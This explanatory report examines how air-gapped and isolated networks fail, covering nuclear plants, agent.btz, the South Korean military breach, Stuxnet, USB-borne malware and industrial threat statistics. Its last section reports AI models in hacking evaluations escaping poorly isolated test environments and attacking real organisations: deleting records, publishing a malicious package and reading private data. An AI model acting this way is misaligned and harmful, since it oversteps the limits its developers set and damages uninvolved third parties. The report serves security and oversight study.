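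The table leaves out an incident at the Hatch plant in Georgia, because it involved no malware or intruder. In 2008 an engineer updated a computer on the business network that exchanged data with a control network. Restarting the computer briefly set the control system's data to zero. The safety system read the zeros as a lack of cooling water and shut the reactor down for 48 hours. The harm didn't come from an isolation failure, because the engineer knew about the connection and only failed to foresee its effect.

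The world had roughly 430 working power reactors on average from 2003 to 2025. Over those 23 years this comes to 430 × 23, or about 9,900 reactor-years. Two crossings give a rate of

2 ÷ 9,900 = 0.02% per reactor per year,

or one for every 5,000 reactor-years. The broad count of four doubles the rate to 0.04%. With only two events, chance alone gives a 95% confidence interval from about 0.002% to 0.07%.

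Undercounting is a larger source of error than chance. An American control systems expert who had trained as a nuclear engineer told Baylon and colleagues that, at a guess, the industry had had about 50 control system incidents, of which only two or three were public. If all 50 had been crossings between 2003 and 2015, the rate for those years would have been about 0.9% per reactor per year, about 45 times the figure from the public cases. The true rate is probably lower, since the expert gave no list or dates and may have included equipment failures that involved no malware. But it is plausible that most incidents are not made public. A Canadian specialist who taught a course for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) told Baylon and colleagues that the course always used the same two or three examples because no other plants had disclosed a breach.

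The head of the IAEA said in 2016 that a cyber attack had disrupted a nuclear power plant, as Digital Substation's *IAEA chief nuclear power plant was disrupted by cyber attack* reports. He didn't name the plant, so we can't tell whether the table already includes it.

The 0.02% figure is best treated as a lower bound on crossings. Starting the count in the year of the first case raises it a little, but leaving out unreported and unnoticed infections almost certainly lowers it by more. Dividing by all reactors, including any that operators have connected on purpose, lowers it further.

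It reveals very little about the prevalence of unknown paths. For crossings that use such paths,

known crossings per reactor-year = prevalence × crossings per path per year × share that become public.

Suppose half of all reactors had a path that their operators didn't know about, something crossed each path once every 50 years on average, and one crossing in 50 became public. Public cases would then occur at 0.02% of reactors a year. The rate would be the same if only 2% of reactors had such a path, something crossed each one every 20 years, and one crossing in five became public. Unknown paths are 25 times as common in the first example, but the public cases fit both equally well. Gundremmingen weakens the comparison further, because its malware probably came in by a path that the operator knew about.

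Slammer provides slightly better evidence, because it sent itself to random internet addresses and so probed a great many networks within days. The United States had 104 licensed reactors at the time, and the worm is publicly known to have entered the plant network at one of them. That is about 1%, with a 95% confidence interval from nearly zero to 5%. This figure again probably underestimates how common unknown connections were, because a plant with one would not have been counted if the connection blocked port 1434, if the plant had no vulnerable server, or if it did not disclose the infection.

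Inspections of a random sample of plants would give a much better answer. The NRC told Markey in 2003 that it had carried out pilot studies at four of the 104, including attempts to break in, and had found "common vulnerabilities relating to the network architecture". It did not say that it had found an unknown path at all four. If it had found one at each, the lower limit on the prevalence would still be only 47%, assuming the four were typical of the rest.

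## Classified military networks

Armed forces can do more than a power company to keep a network isolated. They can give secret work its own computers, train the people who use them and court-martial anyone who breaks the rules. Even so, malware reached classified American networks on a USB drive in 2008, and hackers got into South Korea's internal military network in 2016 through a connector that somebody had left plugged in. Officials in both countries had thought attackers could not reach these networks.

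### How agent.btz reached classified networks

The US military runs separate networks for different levels of secrecy. NIPRNET carries unclassified traffic, SIPRNET secret and JWICS top secret. In 2008 a worm called agent.btz spread on classified and unclassified systems. In his 2010 article *Defending a New Domain*, William Lynn, then deputy secretary of defence, called it the most significant breach of US military computers ever.

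The worm was simple. *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack* (Shachtman, 2010) describes it as a variant of SillyFDC, a three-year-old worm that copies itself from a removable drive to a computer and from there to other drives. The autorun feature in Windows started any program on a drive as soon as someone plugged the drive in, so nobody had to open a file.

According to Lynn, the infection began when someone put an infected drive into a military laptop at a base in the Middle East. The worm then uploaded itself onto a network run by US Central Command, which directs American operations in the region. In a talk at the Council on Foreign Relations, *Foreign Affairs LIVE*, Lynn said the worm reached the classified networks on a thumb drive that was carrying data from the unclassified ones. Until then, he said, "we did not think our classified networks could be penetrated".

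The Pentagon's leaders were wrong about how isolated their classified networks were, but the route in was hardly hidden. Staff carried files across by hand on drives, which Shirey's definition of an air gap allows. As at Gundremmingen, the people in charge may well have known this and misjudged what else the drives could carry.

In a popular version of the story, told in Engadget's *Thumb drive-based malware attack led to formation of US Cyber Command* (2010), someone found the drive in the car park of a Defense Department facility, which makes the infection sound like a trick. Lynn's article, which Engadget cites, mentions no car park. The difference matters for prevention because training staff to leave stray drives alone would stop the attack Engadget describes, but not a worm on a drive that staff already use for their work.

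MeriTalk's *Four Horsemen Reflect on Creation of CYBERCOM* reports on a 2024 panel of officials who helped set up Cyber Command, the military organisation that grew out of the incident. One of them, Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency (NSA), credited the NSA with detecting the malware. MeriTalk says the drive was found in Afghanistan, while Lynn wrote of a base in the Middle East. Both could be right if the infection began in one place and staff found an infected drive in the other. Neither account dates the first infection, so they don't show how long the worm went unnoticed.

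It is also unclear whether the worm did any harm. Lynn wrote that a foreign intelligence agency had put the code on the drive, and that data could have gone to servers under foreign control. Officers who worked on the clean-up told Shachtman that they doubted a foreign agency had put it there and couldn't confirm that any data had left. The security company Symantec had rated SillyFDC a "very low" risk in 2007. SIPRNET and JWICS also had only very limited connections to the public internet, which would have made it hard for an outsider to use a back door on them. When Shachtman raised these doubts, Lynn replied that the worm "was tied to" a foreign intelligence service, which is a weaker claim than the one in his article. He agreed that the worm wasn't the most capable threat, but argued that a breach by such a weak threat showed the need for a new strategy.

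If the doubters are right, separation still helped, even though it failed to keep the worm out. The worm needed one crossing to get in and another to send anything out, and nobody has publicly shown that the second one happened. Lynn's worry about stolen data was still reasonable, because a drive that went back to an unclassified computer could have carried files out.

### The clean-up and the drive ban

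The military took nearly 14 months to remove the worm, according to Shachtman, partly because it did not know what was on its networks. General Kevin Chilton, who led US Strategic Command, asked how many computers there were and how staff had configured them, and still had no answer after more than a month. Stephen Davis, another member of the 2024 panel, remembered the same problem. By 2010 Lynn could give approximate totals of 15,000 networks and seven million devices, with more than 90,000 people maintaining them full time. The military clearly had plenty of trained staff, but without a list of its computers it couldn't vouch for how each one was connected.

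In November 2008 Strategic Command banned USB drives and other flash media. *Military officials ease thumb drive, flash media bans* (Garamone, 2010) reports that staff had to find other ways to move data between machines. Route Fifty's *DOD lifts ban on USB drives* (2010) calls the ban unpopular and potentially unenforceable.

The ban lasted 15 months. Inside Defense reported that on 12 February 2010 Strategic Command allowed drives back on all three networks, including the two classified ones. According to FCW's *DOD details strict flash drive rules* (2010), the government had to have bought the drive and still own it, and staff could use it only as a last resort, when no authorised network could do the job. The Pentagon had tried to close this path, found that it needed the drives, and settled for controlling their use. Byres had argued that industrial plants would end up in the same position.

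The new rules didn't last the year on SIPRNET. On 3 December 2010 the Air Force suspended all transfers by removable media there, in an order quoted in Neowin's *US Air Force bans removeable media*. The Air Force's stated reason was that "unauthorized data transfers routinely occur on classified networks using removable media". The order was meant to stop insiders from copying secrets out, while the 2008 ban was meant to stop a worm from spreading, but both can happen through removable media. The Air Force was admitting that people with security clearances regularly broke the rules, despite the threat of court-martial, two years after the worst breach in the military's history.

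It is hard to keep forbidden drives out of every device in an organisation this large. If 99.9% of seven million devices went a year without one being plugged in, 7,000 devices would still have had one, and agent.btz needed only one to start spreading.

### The connector in South Korea

South Korea's military keeps its intranet, which holds internal documents, separate from the network it uses for the internet. In September 2016 hackers got into both, although officials at first believed they had reached only the internet-connected network.

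The hackers had exploited a flaw in what the military called a vaccine routing server ("vaccine" is the usual Korean word for antivirus software). Softpedia's *South Korea's Military Cyber Command Suffers Embarrassing Hack* reports that this server inspected internet traffic for over 20,000 military computers. Officials said in October that the server had never been directly connected to the intranet. Kim Jin-pyo, an opposition member of the parliament's defence committee, concluded from this that the hackers had probably not stolen anything sensitive, according to Security Affairs' *South Korea's military cyber command was hacked last month*.

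In December the defence ministry gave a very different account. Arab Times, citing the Yonhap news agency, reported that malware had infected 3,200 computers, of which 700 (22%) were linked to the intranet. The defence minister's computer was also affected. The hackers entered the intranet through a server at the armed forces' main information centre, and that server was connected to the information systems of the army, navy and air force.

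According to Business Insider, the link was a single computer plugged into both networks, like the dual-homed machines that Milne's testers found at an energy company. A lawmaker named Rhee said that staff "should have removed the connector jack immediately after maintenance work". The link was apparently meant to be temporary but stayed in place because nobody unplugged it.

In that remark, Rhee didn't say who fitted the connector or when. Softpedia's *South Korea's Military Network Hacked by North Korea* reports that the hackers installed their malware in August and broke in on 23 September, so the link existed by that date, and perhaps weeks or years earlier. Whoever did the maintenance presumably knew about it, but the officials who denied any direct connection in October, after the hackers had used it, evidently did not. This is an isolation failure in the strict sense, and a clearer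 one than agent.btz.

The ministry blamed "administrative carelessness and violation of regulation". Its rules allowed staff to connect a military computer to the internet only if it stored no classified information, and required them to delete all data when they finished their work. These rules can fail if one user forgets to follow them even once.

Carelessness is only part of the explanation. According to Business Insider, the hackers had first broken into a South Korean security company and hidden in software that the military used. A military intranet needs antivirus updates, just as a disconnected plant does. Security software runs on many computers and has broad privileges on each, so one compromised product can defeat the protection of all of them at once. If that account is right, this was a common-cause failure, and better discipline among users wouldn't have prevented it.

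The damage that officials reported also grew over time. Early in December investigators still said that the hackers had stolen nothing from the server itself, according to Arab Times, so the case looked like evidence that isolation worked. But IBTimes UK's *South Korean defence ministry's cyber wing attacked by suspected North Korean hackers* reports that the ministry, which had earlier played the attack down, also admitted that some confidential data had leaked. In October 2017 officials confirmed that North Korea had taken more than 200 gigabytes, including plans for fighting a war alongside the United States, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Compromise of South Korean government computers (2016)*.

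The confirmed loss is much larger than any that investigators have shown for agent.btz, probably because of the live connection. Softpedia reports that the hackers gained full remote control of the systems, so they could look around and choose what to copy.

In 2020, South Korea's inspectors of defence information systems still had no standard list of things to look for, which made weaknesses harder to find, according to Asia Business Daily's *Hackers Targeting Military Secrets... Majority from Chinese IP Addresses*. An inspector with such a list might well catch a leftover connector.

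### Audits of weapons and missile-defence sites

Two major American audits from 2018 measured how well the military protected its systems, but neither counted unknown connections. Such a count should give a fairer picture than known breaches do, because auditors can also examine systems where nothing has gone wrong.

*Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), covers tests from 2012 to 2017 in which the Pentagon's own testers attacked weapon systems under development. The testers found serious weaknesses in nearly all of the systems. In one test, two people got into a system in an hour and took full control of it in a day.

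The officials in charge of these weapons were more confident than the test results justified. IEEE-USA InSight reports that the officials GAO met believed their systems were secure and were quick to dismiss some test results as unrealistic. *DOD Weapon System Cybersecurity* (Chitikila, 2019), a GAO presentation about the report, adds that officials pointed to the controls they had in place and did not understand the threat. Staff at Davis-Besse had likewise trusted their firewall.

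The officials' objection has some merit. If testers start with a password or a connection that a real attacker would have to obtain, their success doesn't show that an outsider could get in. But a foreign intelligence service may have years to find a way in, while testers usually have weeks, so giving testers a head start can be sensible. A test of this kind measures how far an intruder could get after crossing the boundary, but not how many systems have a path across it.

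"Nearly all" also applies only to systems that the Pentagon had tested. The Pentagon began routinely checking new weapons for such weaknesses only in 2014, and many systems had never been checked (Center for Public Integrity, 2018), so officials' confidence in those systems was not based on testing.

The second audit is closer to the question because it looked only at classified networks. The DoD Inspector General's *Security Controls at DoD Facilities for Protecting Ballistic Missile Defense System* (2018) examined how well sites protected technical information about missile defence. The audit excluded unclassified networks because they did not handle this information, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Ballistic Missiles Have Poor Security Controls*. Homeland Security Today reports that the auditors visited five of the 104 sites worldwide that handled the information.

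At three of the five sites, staff had not fixed known weaknesses in the network, according to Nextgov's *Poor Security Could Leave U.S. Defenseless Against Missile Attacks* (2018). The auditors also found no intrusion detection where there should have been, so a report of no crossings from such a site would be weak evidence that none had occurred. They recommended a plan for protecting and monitoring data on removable media, eight years after the Pentagon had allowed drives back onto classified networks under strict conditions.

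Five sites are too few for a useful estimate. If they were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the share of sites with unfixed weaknesses would run from about 15% to 95%. Even if the auditors had searched all five for unknown connections and found none, up to 45% of such sites could still have had one.

The DoD Inspector General audited seven contractors' sites for the report *Logical and Physical Access Controls at Missile Defense Agency Contractor Locations*. As quoted by Homeland Security Today, the office found systemic weaknesses in how contractors controlled network access, fixed known flaws and reviewed system logs.

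### The dish on USS Manchester

In all these cases the people responsible had made mistakes, but senior sailors on USS Manchester, an American warship with a crew of 80 to 120, deliberately connected the ship to the internet and hid what they had done.

The Navy restricts internet access at sea to save bandwidth for operations and to protect against cyber attacks. KPBS (2024) reports that in the spring of 2023, 17 chiefs (senior enlisted sailors) on a warship got around this with a dish for Starlink, a satellite internet service that anyone can buy. They wanted to use social media, check sports scores and watch films. The equipment cost $2,800, according to ABC News' *Navy officer demoted after installing unauthorized satellite dish on warship*. Grisel Marrero, the ship's command senior chief, led the scheme. She had worked as an information systems technician, so a lack of training can't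 explain the breach.

The chiefs secretly mounted the dish on the outside of the ship and disguised their Wi-Fi network as a printer (Fortune, 2024). When superiors grew suspicious and questioned Marrero, she denied it more than once and gave the commanding officer falsified documents (Navy Times, *How Navy chiefs conspired to get themselves illegal warship Wi-Fi*, 2024). The dish was discovered about four months into the deployment.

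The seventeen people who knew about the connection made up between 14% and 21% of the crew, but the ship's commander did not know. A survey would have missed the connection if it had relied on the commander's answers or on documents, which would have been forged. Finding it would have required searching the ship or listening for its radio signals. At Sellafield, too, a regulator had relied on an assurance that turned out to be false.

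The dish may also have broken the isolation of the ship's own systems, depending on which devices used the Wi-Fi. If only personal phones and tablets used it, the ship's networks had no new path to the internet. But a single work laptop that used the Wi-Fi while plugged into one of those networks would have connected that network to the internet. Staff in the control room that Thom described had also wanted email and the web at work. Armed forces can forbid such connections more forcefully than a factory can, but their staff want the same access, and a dish or a phone is now cheap enough for a few colleagues to buy.

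### What secrecy hides

The public learned about these failures because someone had a reason to reveal them. Lynn declassified the agent.btz breach while arguing for a new strategy. Navy Times obtained the Manchester records through a freedom of information request, about a year after the Navy quietly removed Marrero from her post. Lynn also wrote that the 2008 breach "was not the only successful penetration" of American military networks, but did not say how many others there were or whether they involved classified systems.

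Classified networks that have stayed isolated are just as hard to count. One that has done so for 20 years makes no news, and its owner has little reason to tell anyone that it exists. The public record can therefore make military isolation look either worse or better than it is, because it leaves out both these networks and unpublicised failures of isolation, and outsiders cannot tell which omission has the larger effect.

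The available cases prove that isolation failures happen on military networks, but they can't support even a rough estimate of how often. Suppose that the American and South Korean breaches were the only crossings onto classified military networks in the two countries in 20 years. If the countries had 100 such networks between them, the rate would be 2 ÷ (100 × 20), or 0.1% per network per year. With 10,000 networks, it would be 0.001%. Lynn's total of 15,000 doesn't give the number of classified networks, because it includes unclassified ones and he gave no breakdown. Undisclosed crossings could also raise either rate by an unknown amount.

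Armed forces could publish the share of their classified networks found to have unknown connections without revealing much sensitive information. The inspector general's report on missile defence disclosed the number of sites visited and the total number of sites, and blacked out other details. Auditors could search a random sample of classified networks and publish the results in the same way.

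## Removable media

Agent.btz entered a classified network on a USB drive. An inspector who traced every cable would have missed this path, because a USB drive is connected only while someone is using it. Removable media are the usual way for spies to reach air-gapped systems. In 2021 the antivirus company ESET reviewed 17 sets of malware built for that purpose, and all of them relied on USB drives.

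### A slow channel in both directions

As Byres argued, updates have to get into an isolated system. Data also has to come out, such as production records for managers or logs for a vendor looking for a fault. Cybersecurity Help's *17 malicious frameworks target air-gapped networks for espionage* explains that, without a cable, the only way to move any of this is to connect a physical device such as a flash drive or an external disk.

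If someone carries the same drive back and forth between an isolated computer and an outside one, malware can use it to communicate in both directions without that person's knowledge. Malware on the outside computer hides instructions on the drive. Malware on the isolated computer reads them and leaves its results in the same place, and the outside computer collects the results when the drive returns.

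Removable media can carry a lot of data, but each exchange is slow. A 64-gigabyte drive that makes one trip a week moves as much data as a continuous connection of about 0.85 megabits a second. Four such drives could have held the roughly 200 gigabytes that North Korea took from South Korea's military. But an intruder who waits a week for each answer gets only 52 exchanges a year, while one with a live connection can have thousands in an afternoon. This delay supports Ferguson's claim that separation removes most threats.

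A site can keep removable media from carrying data out by bringing files in on write-once discs and destroying each disc after use. This protects secrets, but it doesn't stop malware that can work without reporting back.

### Stuxnet at Natanz

Stuxnet was malware of that kind. It sabotaged centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main uranium enrichment plant. Its developers evidently planned for a target they couldn't reach over the internet. Most accounts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has acknowledged involvement.

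Siemens controllers at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant ran the centrifuges and the valves around them, and engineers programmed the controllers from Windows computers running Siemens's Step 7 software. Published accounts agree that this equipment had no internet connection, but Iran has never released a network diagram that would let outsiders check. Ralph Langner, a German control-systems consultant who analysed Stuxnet, argued in *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013) that the attackers got around the separation by infecting contractors, who had legitimate access to the plant and were easier to attack than the plant itself.

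Records inside the worm support the first half of this argument. Each copy of Stuxnet kept a list of the computers it had passed through. *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011), a report by the security company Symantec, used 3,280 copies to trace about 12,000 infections back to ten initial infections at five organisations in Iran between June 2009 and May 2010. At one of the five, a single USB drive had apparently infected three computers. The Russian antivirus company Kaspersky Lab named the five organisations in 2014, and most of them supplied industrial automation.

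The records don't show how the worm got from a contractor into the plant. An engineer may have carried it in without knowing. David Sanger of the New York Times reported in 2012, from interviews with officials, that the operation relied on both spies and unwitting helpers with access to Natanz. In 2019 Kim Zetter and Huib Modderkolk reported in Yahoo News that an Iranian engineer recruited by Dutch intelligence helped get the malware in. But in 2024 Modderkolk wrote in the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant that the agent was a Dutch engineer and that the malware reportedly arrived with a water pump. Langner objected that a water pump can't carry a copy of Stuxnet. These stories depend heavily on unnamed officials, and nobody has published a document that would establish how the worm got in.

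More than one of the stories could be true, because the attackers released several versions. In 2013 Symantec described an early version that could spread only inside Step 7 project files, so somebody had to open an infected file on the right computer. An insider would have been very useful for delivering it. The 2009 and 2010 versions could spread by themselves from a contractor's computer.

Even the contractors' infections may not all have come from USB drives. One copy reached its first victim about 12 hours after the attackers compiled it, which Kaspersky Lab thought was too soon for someone to have delivered a drive. If the clocks on both computers were right, the attackers probably reached that company over the internet and needed a drive or laptop only to get from there to the isolated system.

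Stuxnet went unnoticed for at least a year. VirusBlokAda, a small antivirus company in Belarus, found it in June 2010 while helping a customer in Iran whose computers kept restarting. Somebody had uploaded the early version to a public virus-scanning site in November 2007, but Symantec did not recognise it until more than five years later. Nobody has established when Stuxnet entered Natanz, so how long it was there is unknown. Staff there must have seen centrifuges fail. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that the plant replaced about 1,000 of them in late 2009 or early 2010. But the worm hid its changes from the operators, who would have had little reason to suspect the computers.

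It is also unclear whether Stuxnet ever got out of the plant. By September 2010 it had infected about 100,000 computers around the world. Sanger's sources believed it had escaped on an engineer's laptop, which would be a second crossing, this time outward. Symantec's records suggest the wider spread began with the contractors, in which case the copies inside Natanz may have stayed there. The records are better evidence, because the worm made them automatically and Sanger's sources may have been guessing.

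Natanz, like Gundremmingen, is certainly a crossing, but it may not be an isolation failure because the plant's managers may have knowingly let contractors connect laptops and drives.

### Malware built for air gaps

ESET's 2021 review counted only malware that sets up a hidden offline means of communication between an air-gapped system and the attacker, as Dorais-Joncas and Muñoz (2022) explain in *Jumping the air gap*, their slides for a conference talk. This excludes ordinary worms that happen to reach an isolated computer. The 17 toolkits the review counted, which ESET calls frameworks, were discovered over 15 years. SecurityWeek reports that all of them attacked only Windows computers, and Cybersecurity Help quotes the review as finding that they all had the same purpose, espionage.

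Dorais-Joncas and Muñoz divide the toolkits into connected and offline ones. A connected toolkit also infects a computer with internet access, so the attackers can send instructions and receive files remotely while the victim's own staff carry the drive. An offline toolkit has no such computer, so somebody has to carry the drive for the attackers. Checking the staff's loyalty but not their drives would protect a site only against offline toolkits.

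Four of the 17 frameworks came to light in the first half of 2020, according to Vumetric's *Researches Detail 17 Malicious Frameworks Used to Attack Air-Gapped Networks* (2021). The other 13 had come to light at about one a year. SecurityWeek treats the increase as proof of growing interest among attackers, but a toolkit can be years old when somebody finds it, so researchers may just have been looking harder.

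The review also doesn't show how many networks the toolkits entered. One toolkit might have reached a hundred air-gapped networks and another none. Antivirus companies learn about malware mostly from computers that send them reports, which isolated computers can't do. The 17 toolkits are therefore probably the ones whose authors were careless or unlucky on connected computers.

Malware that crosses air gaps can stay hidden for years. ESET's *GoldenJackal APT group, with air-gap-capable tools, targets systems in Europe* (2024) describes two campaigns by the spying group GoldenJackal. The group had used custom tools against air-gapped systems at a South Asian country's embassy in Belarus since at least August 2019. Between May 2022 and March 2024, it repeatedly used a newer, modular set against a government organisation in an EU country. Infosecurity Magazine's *Advanced Threat Group GoldenJackal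 Exploits Air-Gapped Systems* lists three tools used at the embassy: one moved malicious files on USB drives, one was a back door, and one collected documents and sent them out.

The researchers discovered the embassy attack only by working backwards from the newer tools, according to WeLiveSecurity, ESET's research site. The embassy tools were first publicly described five years and two months after their first known use in August 2019. This is an upper limit on how long the attack went undetected after that date, because the embassy may have noticed something earlier and kept quiet.

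ESET points out that up-to-date security software can block several of the techniques these toolkits use. But updating an air-gapped computer every day means carrying files to it every day, and each transfer is another chance for malware to get in.

### Sound, light and radio

Researchers have shown in laboratories that malware can leak data from an air-gapped computer through sound, light or radio waves. None of the 17 toolkits ESET studied depended on such a channel, although ESET's definition would have included toolkits that did. If the 17 were a random sample, we could be 95% confident that fewer than about 16% of all such toolkits depend on one. They are not a random sample, because a toolkit that never used a USB drive might be harder to find.

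The documented uses of radio in real operations involved planted hardware. David Sanger and Thom Shanker reported in the New York Times in January 2014 that the US National Security Agency had, since at least 2008, used tiny transmitters hidden in USB plugs and circuit boards to reach computers that weren't online. Soviet spies had earlier bugged typewriters at the American embassy in Moscow. The bugs used radio to transmit what the staff typed, and some had been in place for about eight years when the NSA found them in 1984. In both cases somebody had to get at the equipment first, so a site worried about radio leaks should check what it buys and who repairs it before it spends money on shielding the walls.

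### Drives left on a campus

Many stories about USB attacks, including the popular version of the agent.btz story, begin with somebody finding a drive on the ground. In *Users Really Do Plug in USB Drives They Find*, Tischer, Durumeric and colleagues (2016) tested whether people would connect such a drive. In April 2015 they left 297 drives around the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign, in car parks, hallways, classrooms, common areas and outdoor spaces. Some drives were plain, and others had keys attached, a return address, or a label reading "confidential" or "final exam solutions".

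The files on each drive had names that suggested documents or photographs but were web pages. When someone opened one, the computer fetched an image from the researchers' server, which recorded the time. The files ran no code on anyone's computer.

People took 290 of the drives (98%) and opened files on 135 (45%). The first person opened a file within six minutes, and half of the 135 drives had been on the ground for less than 6.9 hours. The researchers couldn't tell whether anyone had plugged in the other 155 drives taken, so the share plugged in was between 45% and 98%.

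A drive's appearance made little difference. People opened 29% of those with a return address and 45% of the plain ones, a gap that could be due to chance. In a follow-up survey, 68% of respondents said they wanted to find the owner and 18% said they were curious. The first group may have overstated their good intentions, since nearly half of the people who found a drive with both a résumé and holiday photographs opened a photograph first. Two thirds of respondents took no precautions. Five people protected their main computer by opening the drive on one they were willing to lose or on a university computer, which passed the risk to their employer.

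The experiment measures carelessness with unknown drives, not the chance of malware crossing an air gap. The researchers' server could record only computers that were online, so a drive opened on an air-gapped machine would have counted as unopened. Students on a campus also have fewer rules to follow than operators in a control room. Opening a file also doesn't mean the computer is infected. Windows no longer runs programs from a USB drive automatically, as it did when agent.btz spread. However, Tischer and colleagues note that a drive with altered firmware can still attack a computer as soon as someone connects it.

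The results suggest that training alone won't keep unknown drives out. If trained staff open only 5% of the drives they find, and they find 20, there is still a 64% chance that they will open at least one, assuming each decision is independent. Computers that accept only drives the site has issued would be a better defence, but even they would not have stopped a contractor at Natanz who brought an approved drive containing an infected project file.

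### How often drives bring malware to industrial computers

In the second quarter of 2026, Kaspersky's software blocked threats from removable media on 0.24% of the industrial computers it monitored, according to *Threat landscape for industrial automation systems Q2 2026* (2026), a quarterly report from the company's industrial security team, Kaspersky ICS CERT. The table also gives figures for late 2025 from the team's *Threat landscape for industrial automation systems Q4 2025* (2026).

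| Quarter | Removable media | Email | Internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 0.33% | 3.01% | 7.99% |
| Q4 2025 | 0.31% | 2.76% | 7.67% |
| Q1 2026 | 0.26% | 2.59% | 7.88% |
| Q2 2026 | 0.24% | 2.84% | 7.61% |

The share for removable media fell by 27% over these three quarters, while the share for the internet fell by 5%. The latest share for removable media is the lowest in the three years the newer report covers. Staff may be using fewer drives, or fewer of the drives may be infected, but the figures don't show which.

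At 0.24% a quarter, the software blocks a threat from removable media on about one computer a year at a site with 100 typical computers. Across regions, the rate ranged from 0.04% in Australia and New Zealand to 1.11% in Africa. Electricity companies had the highest rate of any industry, 0.43%, and those in East Asia reached 1.34%. IntelFusions' *Backdoor surge pushes East Asia up industrial malware ranks* (2026) reports that the electricity industry ranked first again in the third quarter.

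Kaspersky counts a computer as attacked if the company's software blocked at least one malicious file or connection during the period. The figures therefore measure failed attempts rather than breaches, and they leave out anything the software missed.

The sample is a bigger problem for estimating what happens on isolated systems. It includes only computers that run Kaspersky's software and whose owners have agreed to share data through the company's cloud service. An air-gapped computer can't send such reports by itself, and Kaspersky recommends a private version of the service to organisations that restrict outgoing data, so the sample must consist largely of computers with some outside connection. Kaspersky ICS CERT also notes that when its software blocks a threat from the internet, the computer must have had access to outside services at that moment, so at least 7.61% of these industrial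 computers did. On isolated computers, where staff have no other way to move files, the share for removable media could be much higher than 0.24%.

The software can't always identify where a threat came from. It blocked worms on 1.43% of the computers and viruses on 1.29%, and both spread through industrial networks mainly on removable media and shared network folders. Some of those infections probably began with a drive that the software never identified as the source.

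Most of the worms and viruses on the drives are variants of malware from around 2010 or newer programs that use a victim's computer to mine cryptocurrency. The servers that controlled much of the old malware have shut down, so it can no longer receive commands, but it can still crash programs or change a computer's settings. An infected file can also sit unopened for a long time. In the third quarter of 2026, detections of XRed, a back door from 2024, surged in East Asia, mainly in mainland China. IntelFusions reports that the surge apparently began when people opened infected files already stored on their computers. If the same thing happened on an isolated system, removing its USB ports just beforehand would not help, because the infected files would already be on it.

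Attacks on Russian government bodies through removable media rose by 25% between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, according to Kaspersky data in CNews' *Количество кибератак на госучреждения в России через съемные носители в 2026 г* (2026). This rise doesn't contradict the decline in the industrial series, which counts affected computers rather than attacks. The article suggests that the government bodies had tightened their web filtering and that attackers may have turned to local routes instead. If this explanation is right, a site that closes its network connections should expect more malware to arrive on drives.

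## AI test environments that were believed to be sealed

In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic found that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests that should have had no internet access. Another company, Irregular, had built the test environments, and neither company knew that models could reach the internet from them. Anthropic counted six such runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. That figure counts only the runs in which a model used an open connection to do harm, so it doesn't measure how often isolation failed.

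### Hacking exercises with a way out

Before releasing a model, AI developers test how well it can hack. They often use capture-the-flag exercises, in which a tester invents a company, hides a piece of text (the flag) on one of its machines, and tells the model to break in and find it. In each attempt, called a run, the model works alone for hours, issuing commands and reading the results, and a transcript records everything it writes and does. Developers switch off the filters that stop public versions of their models from hacking, to measure what the model itself can do.

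An exercise like this is safe only if the evaluation environment is isolated. Irregular's environments were meant to be logically isolated, and Anthropic later admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on this single layer of defence. In its prompts, Anthropic told Claude that there was no internet access but set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag.

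Anthropic checked its own tests only because OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. Two days later Anthropic began searching its transcripts for similar incidents and identified three within a day, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It found a fourth in August.

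| Model | Runs | Why it looked outside the exercise | How it reached the internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | It could not find the flag on the intended target | Its own machine had direct access |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | A document in the exercise mentioned a public software package | It found credentials that gave access |
| Internal research model | 1 | The environment shut its target down after 24 hours | Through the target machines, which had access |
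| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | It had accidentally made its target unreachable | By the same route as the research model |

Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with almost the same name as the invented one. In the run Anthropic studied most closely, it downloaded user records and deleted a user's account. Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library that supplies most Python software, and 15 real systems installed it before PyPI removed it about an hour later. One of those systems was a security company's scanner, which leaked credentials that the model used to get into the company's database. The research model scanned about 9,000 addresses and broke into systems near its missing target, then stopped when it recognised a real company.

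The early version of Opus 4.6 first tried to abandon the exercise, but the command for doing so failed because of a separate misconfiguration in Anthropic's software. The model tried the command seven more times during the run. It eventually got into an outside organisation's machine and read one person's private information.

The research model's targets were in effect dual-homed, because they were connected to both the exercise network and the internet. A tester who only tried to open a website from the model's own machine could have wrongly concluded that the environment was sealed.

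Anthropic blames a misunderstanding with Irregular but does not explain what each side had understood. Dan Lahav, Irregular's chief executive, said in November that the isolation controls had not been configured for the tests and that his company corrected this the same day, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access*. If he is right, somebody had failed to turn on controls that were not themselves flawed, and both companies assumed they were working. This is an isolation failure in the strict sense, and the prompts are a written record of what Anthropic believed at the time, which is often the hardest thing to establish.

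The fault went unnoticed for about six months, from the Opus 4.6 run in January until Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations on 23 July, and took far less time to repair. The path was probably not open continuously, since testers set up these environments for particular runs. But the research model left by the same route in April or later, so the faulty setup was evidently used more than once.

Nobody outside the two companies reported the incidents either. PyPI's security systems removed the malicious package automatically. Anthropic tried to contact the three organisations from the July report, and the two it reached had not noticed the intrusions.

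### What the first review missed

In July, Anthropic had used AI agents to choose which transcripts to examine, and the agents missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff found these runs, which included the January incident, in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published in September, therefore gives a total of four incidents and seven runs.

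In July, Anthropic wrote that the Opus 4.7 runs had extracted credentials and gained access to several hundred rows of a company's data. The September report adds that the model modified and deleted records. The known damage from the breach of South Korea's military network also grew as investigators learned more.

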